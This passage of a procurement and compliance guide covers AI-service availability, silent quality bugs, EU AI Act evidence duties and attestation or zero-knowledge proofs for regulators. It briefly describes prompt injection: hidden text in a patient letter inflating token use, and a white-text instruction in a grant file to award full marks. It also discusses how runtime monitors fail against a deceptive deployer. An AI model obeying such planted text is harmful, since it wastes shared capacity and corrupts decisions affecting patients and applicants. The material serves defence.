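| Time without a disruption relevant to developers, January 2025 to October 2026 | About 94.8% | About 94.5% |
| Time with no open incident for Claude or ChatGPT, 90 days to late November 2026 | 79.85% | 73.41% |

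Notebookcheck collected the figures in the first row. The second row comes from *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, which lists 838 hours of disruption for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI. The percentages assume that those hours didn't overlap. For the last row, Pulsetic, a monitoring company, counted all the time an incident was open on the status page. This exaggerates the harm, because an incident can stay open for days while affecting few users. None of these measures gives the share of one customer's requests that failed. OpenAI warns on its status page that its figures are averages across all tiers and models, and that a customer's availability may differ.

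A low count may also reflect poor reporting. *AIDA* lists zero hours of developer disruption for Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock combined, despite Microsoft's 20-hour alert in March. The registry may define disruption more narrowly than Microsoft does, but the clinic shouldn't take the zero to mean these services never failed.

User complaints are a source of evidence outside the providers' control. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports on complaints to Downdetector, a website where people report outages. Across six AI and cloud services, the number of days with unusually many complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude also had far more users by then, so the increase doesn't show how much less reliable it had become. ChatGPT's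 trend is more informative, since its typical daily complaints almost halved between April 2025 and April 2026 even though it had more than 900 million weekly users.

The clinic's best record of availability is its own. Its software should log every request, the time to a complete answer and any error, and send a made-up test note every five minutes during opening hours. That makes 2,520 test notes in a month like November, and the contract allows about 12 of them to fail. Sending some directly to the provider would help show whether the reseller caused a failure. The test notes can miss an outage shorter than five minutes, so the clinic also needs the log of real requests.

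### When the service responds but gives worse answers

A service can meet every definition of availability in these contracts and still give bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

| Bug | What went wrong | Models | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September |
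| Corrupted output | Foreign characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest |
| Word selection | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; fixes on 4 and 12 September |

The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. At a rate of 0.8%, the clinic would expect 40 affected notes out of 5,000, but with sticky routing it might have had hundreds or none.

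The word-selection bug shows how hard such faults can be to find. Anthropic's models run across many chips, which must agree on the most probable next token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the chips could disagree, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together.

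Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases, but none caught the problem. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely changed. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

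The public record was also late. Anthropic's status page entry for these bugs, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, 18 days after the faulty code was deployed.

Anthropic has since written more sensitive evaluations and committed to running quality checks continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this from the postmortem, though the technical detail makes the explanation of these three bugs credible.

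Google's definition of downtime counts only error codes, so a garbled summary would count as a success. To catch such failures, the clinic can put ten known facts in each of its test notes, and have software check the summaries for them. It should plot the share of missing facts each day. It should also ask its doctors to report odd summaries, because users' complaints revealed these bugs before Anthropic's tests did. The contract could treat a sustained rise in the share of missing facts as downtime.

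Access to the same model through a second provider would also have helped. The corruption and word-selection bugs did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud, and misrouting on Amazon's cloud peaked at 0.18% of requests.

### Costly inputs and retired models

An attacker can overload a service with a few requests, because the computing work grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A limit on requests therefore doesn't limit the work. Suppose the reseller buys one unit of GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's Scale Tier, which provides 50,000 tokens a minute, with each output token counting as six. A note of 1,000 tokens with a 300-token summary uses 2,800, so the unit covers 17 notes a minute. If hidden text in a patient's letter makes the model write 8,000 tokens, that one note uses 49,000, almost the whole minute's capacity.

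The reseller can limit the length of each answer, cap each customer's tokens per minute, and stop requests that run too long. The length limit must allow the longest genuine summary, or it will cut off important details. The clinic should also ask whether it has its own quota. If it shares one with the reseller's other customers, an attack on any of them could stop the clinic's summaries, and the upstream SLA would probably treat the resulting errors as quota errors.

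Sometimes the developer withdraws the model for good. The clinic's contract names a model version, so once that version is gone, the reseller can't meet the integrity claim even if its servers never fail. Google promises only 95% uptime for models it designates for "shorter availability". The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives a customer five business days to decide whether to leave after learning of an update that materially reduces the service. That right belongs to the reseller, and five days is too short for doctors to test a replacement. The clinic should ask for several months' notice of any retirement and a period in which the old and new versions both run, so it can compare their summaries.

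### Asking for a rehearsal

A SOC 2 report that includes the availability category can confirm that the reseller tests its recovery plan, but the clinic also needs the results. The clinic should first ask for a load test, in which the reseller sends invented notes at the clinic's busiest rate, then at twice that rate, alongside other customers' normal traffic. The test results should include the share of complete answers that arrive within 20 seconds, because an average can hide failures. If 95% of answers take 5 seconds and 5% take a minute, the average is under 8 seconds, but only 95% arrive in time, which is below the clinic's 99.5% target.

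Failover drills test whether the service can switch to a backup. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, so the reseller should start with drills for infrastructure failures. But a drill that only unplugs a server leaves other causes untested. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into four types, and the clinic can ask for a drill for each type.

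| Type of failure | Possible drill | Result to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Disconnect the main host on a weekday morning | Minutes until the backup returns summaries, and number of notes lost |
| Model configuration | Give one server a wrong setting | Minutes until monitoring notices, and number of bad summaries sent |
| Inference engine | Make the engine hang without returning an error | Share of requests that the backup still completes within 20 seconds |
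| Operations | Have the engineer on duty reverse a faulty update | Minutes until the old version is running |

The drill should move all the traffic at once, as a real failure would. OpenAI advises customers to move traffic to a new model over a few hours, and when its Fast mode is under strain, OpenAI may downgrade requests from a customer whose traffic rises too quickly. A backup that handles 5% of the traffic smoothly may therefore not handle all of it. The reseller should also confirm that the backup runs the contracted model or the listed substitute, and that it protects the notes as well as the main route does, since an outage could otherwise lead to a breach of confidentiality.

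The clinic can compare the recovery time with its monthly allowance of 63 minutes. If the switch takes 12 minutes, five complete failures in opening hours would use 60 of those minutes. One fast drill is weak evidence, since the staff may have prepared for it. Even ten successes in a row would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failover fails no more than 26% of the time. The clinic should ask for the dates and results of every drill, including the failed ones, and for some drills that the engineers didn't know about in advance. Banks in the EU have to test their systems' resilience under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, so a reseller with banking customers may already have such results.

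The clinic should also run its own drill. It can turn the summariser off for a morning, have the doctors work from the full notes, and record how many patients they see and what they miss. If they can't work safely without the summaries, the clinic needs a second supplier or a smaller model on its own machines before it relies on the service.

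## Giving regulators evidence

Regulators can demand documents, inspect offices and impose fines, whereas a clinic that doubts its supplier's evidence can refuse to sign the contract. The EU's AI Act specifies what evidence a company must have ready.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are classified by their purpose. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as AI used in robot-assisted surgery. A tool that only summarises notes for a doctor may fall outside the Act's categories. The clinic would then depend mainly on its contract and on data-protection law.

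Suppose instead that the reseller sells a clinic in Dublin a triage tool that reads patients' notes and ranks emergency patients by urgency. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage. The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so the reseller is the provider even though another company trained the model. If the clinic bought an ordinary summariser and used it to rank emergency patients, the clinic would take on the provider's duties.

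### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares that rule with the properties the clinic cares about.

| Property | What Article 15 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Where appropriate, measures against "confidentiality attacks" | What the reseller itself may read or keep |
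| Integrity | Resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to change the system's outputs, for example by poisoning its training data | Changes that the reseller makes on purpose |
| Availability | As much resilience as possible to errors and faults, perhaps through backups | Any minimum uptime |
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level, which the reseller declares in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

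Article 15 goes further on accuracy than a SOC 2 report or a hardware attestation, because it requires the reseller to measure how often the tool is right and tell the clinic. But it sets no numerical thresholds, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the matching rule for general-purpose models, and notes that earlier research had paid these provisions little attention.

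A reseller that quietly swaps in a cheaper model is not an unauthorised third party, so the Act's cybersecurity paragraph doesn't cover the swap, though other parts of the Act might. The reseller declared the accuracy of the tool it tested, and a weaker model may not reach it. The Act also treats the swap as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, if it affects compliance and the reseller did not plan for it in the original assessment. The reseller can avoid a new assessment by including the substitute model in the first one.

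### The paperwork and who can read it

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the duties in full. For the triage tool, they come in roughly this order:

1. The reseller writes technical documentation that shows how the tool meets the requirements.
2. It builds the tool so that it records events automatically, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months.
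3. It writes instructions for the clinic. These include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that its tests support, and the known circumstances that could lower them.
4. It has the tool assessed, or assesses the tool itself.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.
6. It monitors the tool in use, reports serious incidents and corrects any breach of the rules.

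| Document | The clinic | Authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No right to see it | On request, for ten years after the tool goes on sale | No |
| Logs | Those under its own control | On request | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | In the EU database |
| Declaration of conformity | In the EU database | On request, for the same ten years | In the EU database |

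The registration duty covers Annex III uses such as triage. For a high-risk product not on that list, the public may see little more than the CE mark.

The logging duty need not conflict with the clinic's demand that nobody keep a copy of its notes. The Act requires a record of events relevant to risk and monitoring, but specifies the contents only for certain biometric systems. The reseller could therefore record the time, the model version, the settings and a keyed hash of each note, but not the note itself. The clinic should ask for the list of logged fields before it signs.

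Most Annex III systems get no outside check before they go on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including the one that covers triage. The eighth is biometrics, where an outside body must take part if the provider has not fully applied a harmonised standard or an equivalent specification.

The triage tool will probably need an outside check anyway, because it is likely to count as a medical device. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a system that is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list follows the product law's procedure. For most medical software that guides treatment, this involves a notified body, a private firm that an EU member state has approved to assess products. The notified body checks the AI requirements in the same assessment, and can examine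 the training and test data and run its own tests. If nothing else is enough, it can also demand access to the trained model.

Self-assessment is weaker evidence because the company that wants to sell the tool also decides whether it passes. It is still stronger than a promise on a website, because the company must record its reasons and keep them for ten years, and an authority can later compare them with the tool.

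After the tool goes on sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand its documentation, the data used to train and test it, and in some cases its source code. If one company built both the model and the system, the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system instead. Exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices, which national authorities still supervise.

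The amended Act gives the AI Office broad powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and name the company. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day it refuses.

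The AI Office can also order a company to keep data that the Office needs for an investigation. The clinic's confidentiality claim makes an exception only for court orders, so the claim should also cover orders from regulators and require the same notice within two working days.

The reseller may need evidence that only its inference provider has. The Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will give so that the reseller can comply fully. The July amendments made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. Under this duty, the reseller can ask for the hash of the model's weights or the results of security tests. The clinic has no such right, but it can ask the reseller whether the agreement covers the evidence behind its three claims.

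### Dates and missing standards

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The dates below come from the amending law and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
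| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amended law gives no separate date for a tool in both high-risk groups, so the reseller should prepare for December 2027.

Systems already on the market before their date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system qualifies if the company sold one unit of the same type and model before that date. A private clinic could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 and get none of the Act's documents, because the reseller first sold the tool in early 2027 and never redesigned it. The clinic can ask for the documents in its contract.

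The European Union gives late technical standards as a main reason for postponing the duties. A harmonised standard turns a word like "appropriate" into requirements that an engineer can test. Once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the law. The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules is still a draft, prEN 18282, and neither a draft nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates that presumption. Until the EU lists a finished standard, the reseller has to argue in its own documentation that its protections are good enough, and each authority may judge that argument differently.

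Some companies will have another way to prove compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity rules. Under the amended AI Act, it is enough that a system meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital parts. This applies only to requirements covered by the company's declaration under that law. The triage tool couldn't use this route if it is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

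By August 2027, the Commission has to identify cases where product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's duties for those products. As a result, the reseller will probably need to revise its documentation.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The company that trained the triage tool's underlying model also has duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 then requires the company to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The company must also protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

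The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. They also agree to state which attackers they intend to keep out, which must include insiders and criminals outside the company. For each model, they send the AI Office a report.

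The European Union describes such codes as having limited legal effect, because signing one doesn't create a presumption that the company complies. The larger limitation for the clinic is that the evaluators look for large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, and don't check whether the inference provider deletes patient notes. A model that passes can also still run on a badly protected server.

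### Finance and US practice

EU financial law gives customers stronger rights against their suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, its contract must let the bank and the bank's regulator inspect and audit it. Banks also keep a register of these contracts for their regulators, and the larger ones must have testers simulate an attack on their live systems at least every three years. European regulators directly oversee the suppliers that many banks depend on. The clinic can copy the inspection clause into its own contract, even though it isn't a bank. A reseller that serves banks will already have agreed to such a clause.

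In the US, FedRAMP 20x changes the form of the evidence companies supply to get cloud services approved for government use. The older process relied on long written security plans. Under 20x, companies report on a set of security indicators, test many of them automatically and supply the results in machine-readable form. An agency's software could then check daily whether a server's storage is still encrypted, so the agency wouldn't have to wait for next year's report. But the company's own tools produce much of this data, and a server they don't check can be missing from a machine-readable report as easily as from a written one.

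NIST has started adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays", which select and adjust controls for particular uses, such as AI assistants, AI agents and the development of models. An overlay sets out what an assessor should look for, as the AICPA's draft criteria do for accountants, but it doesn't add a new way of checking.

### Whether attestation could serve a regulator

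These regimes rely mostly on documents and inspections, which show what a company wrote or what an inspector saw on one day. A hardware attestation could show what is running now.

Suppose a notified body approves the triage tool and records the measurement of its software and the hashes of its weights and settings. The reseller's servers then send the authority a fresh attestation every hour, and the authority's software compares each one with the approved values. A mismatch would show that the reseller had changed the tool, and the authority could ask whether the change required a new assessment. The Act doesn't require these checks, but they would address a weakness of any assessment before sale, since the company can change the product afterwards.

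Much of the technology a regulator would need already exists. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an auditor would run almost the same check that a customer's software runs at the start of a private session. Companies such as Apple and Google are already building that check into products because customers want privacy. Using the same systems would be easier for a regulator than persuading companies to build something that earns them nothing. The regulator could also require every request to pass through an approved safety filter without reading anyone's conversations.

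Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't easily inspect the hardware. This is more serious for a regulator than for the clinic because the company under examination may own the machines, as in property attestation.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run, and rates the readiness of each using evidence from four vendors. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production.

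The top rating means only that the technology is in commercial use, not that it is good enough for a regulator or would withstand an attack. Ansari therefore tested the mechanisms separately against four kinds of opponent (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, its users, and people who modify it), each at three levels of skill. The readiness holds only if the deploying company cooperates and the users have low to medium skill. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a deploying company with the resources of a capable state. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove the restrictions inside it, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

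The ratings involve some judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Seven cases are enough to show only that the scale is usable.

The finding about cooperation matters most for the reseller, because one of the opponents in the study is a deploying company that lies about which model it runs. An honest reseller could use today's tools to show an authority that it had kept its promises, but a determined and well-funded one might still deceive the authority. The authority would therefore need to keep its power to inspect.

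Cloud companies' products cover only part of what a regulator would need. Google, Microsoft and Tencent all offer virtual machines with encrypted memory and attestation. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), Microsoft also has a service that runs a language model in such a machine and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the standing instructions. These products send their reports to the customer. To check the triage tool every hour, a regulator would also need the right to receive the reports, software to verify them and staff who understand a failure.

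Bicakci proposes a record that would help with individual complaints. The design is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. They want to keep the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed those rules. For each application, a TEE signs a record that links four things:

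- a hash of the original file
- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- the measurement of the model and the scoring rules
- the model's output

An appeal board could use the record to confirm that the agency applied the declared model and rules to the whole application and didn't alter the score later. The system also logs anything suspicious it removed, such as an instruction in white text to award full marks.

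The triage tool could keep the same kind of record. If a patient waited six hours with a heart attack, an investigator could tell from it whether the approved model had read the complete note. As Bicakci acknowledges for grants, the record wouldn't show whether the decision was good.

Governments may also worry about what a supplier could do to a model after delivery. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's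 speech. An attested hash of the weights could show a customer whether a supplier had changed the model since delivery, but not whether the delivered model behaves in a way the customer would approve of.

### A zero-knowledge design for bank examiners

A bank that uses a model to approve loans has to show examiners that the model works properly and treats applicants fairly. It usually sends them documents, and sometimes the model and customer data as well. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing part of this exchange with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the examiner learns the result without seeing the model or any customer's records.

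The name refers to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Uddin and colleagues treat it as in force. A bank should confirm its status with its supervisor before building on the design, because the design would need a new mapping from rules to proofs if the guidance were revised.

They tested the design on real US mortgage applications from 2022. The main statistic was the demographic-parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 80% of one group and 75% of the other, the gap is 0.05. The procedure had four main steps:

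1. The bank commits to its data, so that it can't change them later.
2. A nonce determines which applications the test will use.
3. The bank splits these into batches of 1,024 and proves the result for each batch.
4. The examiner verifies the proofs and combines the results.

Splitting the data into batches made the test possible. A simpler design that added everything up in one proof failed beyond a few thousand applications because the totals grew too large for it, and a more exact design took too long to prepare. With batches, all 32 proofs covering 32,768 applications passed verification. Each took under four seconds to produce, or about two minutes in total if the bank made them one after another. A second test measured how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. It took 14.7 seconds per batch, or just under eight minutes in total.

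The proofs covered a sample, and the gap they established differed from the true gap by 0.0029. If the regulator's limit were 0.05, an attested gap of 0.02 would be reassuring, but with an attested gap of 0.049 the bank would have to test more applications to settle whether it had met the limit.

This is still a demonstration. The design lists nine elements that an examiner might check, but Uddin and colleagues built and tested proofs for only two kinds of model control, on one type of model and one task. The nonce was a fixed, published string. A real bank that knew it beforehand could work out which applications the test would use and adjust its model to do well on them. The researchers describe an unpredictable nonce but have not built one. Their proof software also can't yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a type of model that lenders often use.

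A TEE could produce the same statistics faster and with less engineering, as Uddin and colleagues acknowledge, but the examiner would have to trust the chip's maker.

### Whether the attested property is the right one

The clinic has no right to see the reseller's model, so secrecy is a good reason for it to want proofs. Secrecy is a weaker reason for a regulator, which can often demand the model, data and source code. Proofs would still reduce the number of people who handle this material, and someone could steal any copy sent to an examiner.

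The stronger argument for proofs and attestations is that regulators can check them at scale. An authority may supervise thousands of systems, and reading the file for one can take weeks. Software can check a proof or an attestation in well under a second and repeat the check whenever the company updates the system. The authority's experts could then spend their time on systems that fail or on complaints from patients.

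However, someone has to decide what the proof should establish, and the mortgage test shows how easily this can go wrong. The data contained a placeholder code in place of a real number, which disrupted the proofs and distorted the fairness statistic itself. A valid proof over those data would have given the examiner the wrong gap. Uddin and colleagues fixed this by publishing their rules for cleaning the data, but an examiner has to read them and judge whether they are sensible.

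Choosing the statistic needs the same judgement. A bank could approve 75% of applicants in both groups while rejecting far more people in one group who would have repaid their loans. A proof that the gap in approval rates is zero would be valid, but the bank could still be treating that group unfairly.

Suppose the triage tool ranks 1,000 emergency patients, ten of whom are having heart attacks. It ranks five of those ten as not urgent and everyone else correctly. This gives it a true accuracy score of 99.5%, which a chip could sign. The regulator would have to ask for the share of heart attacks missed to learn that it was half.
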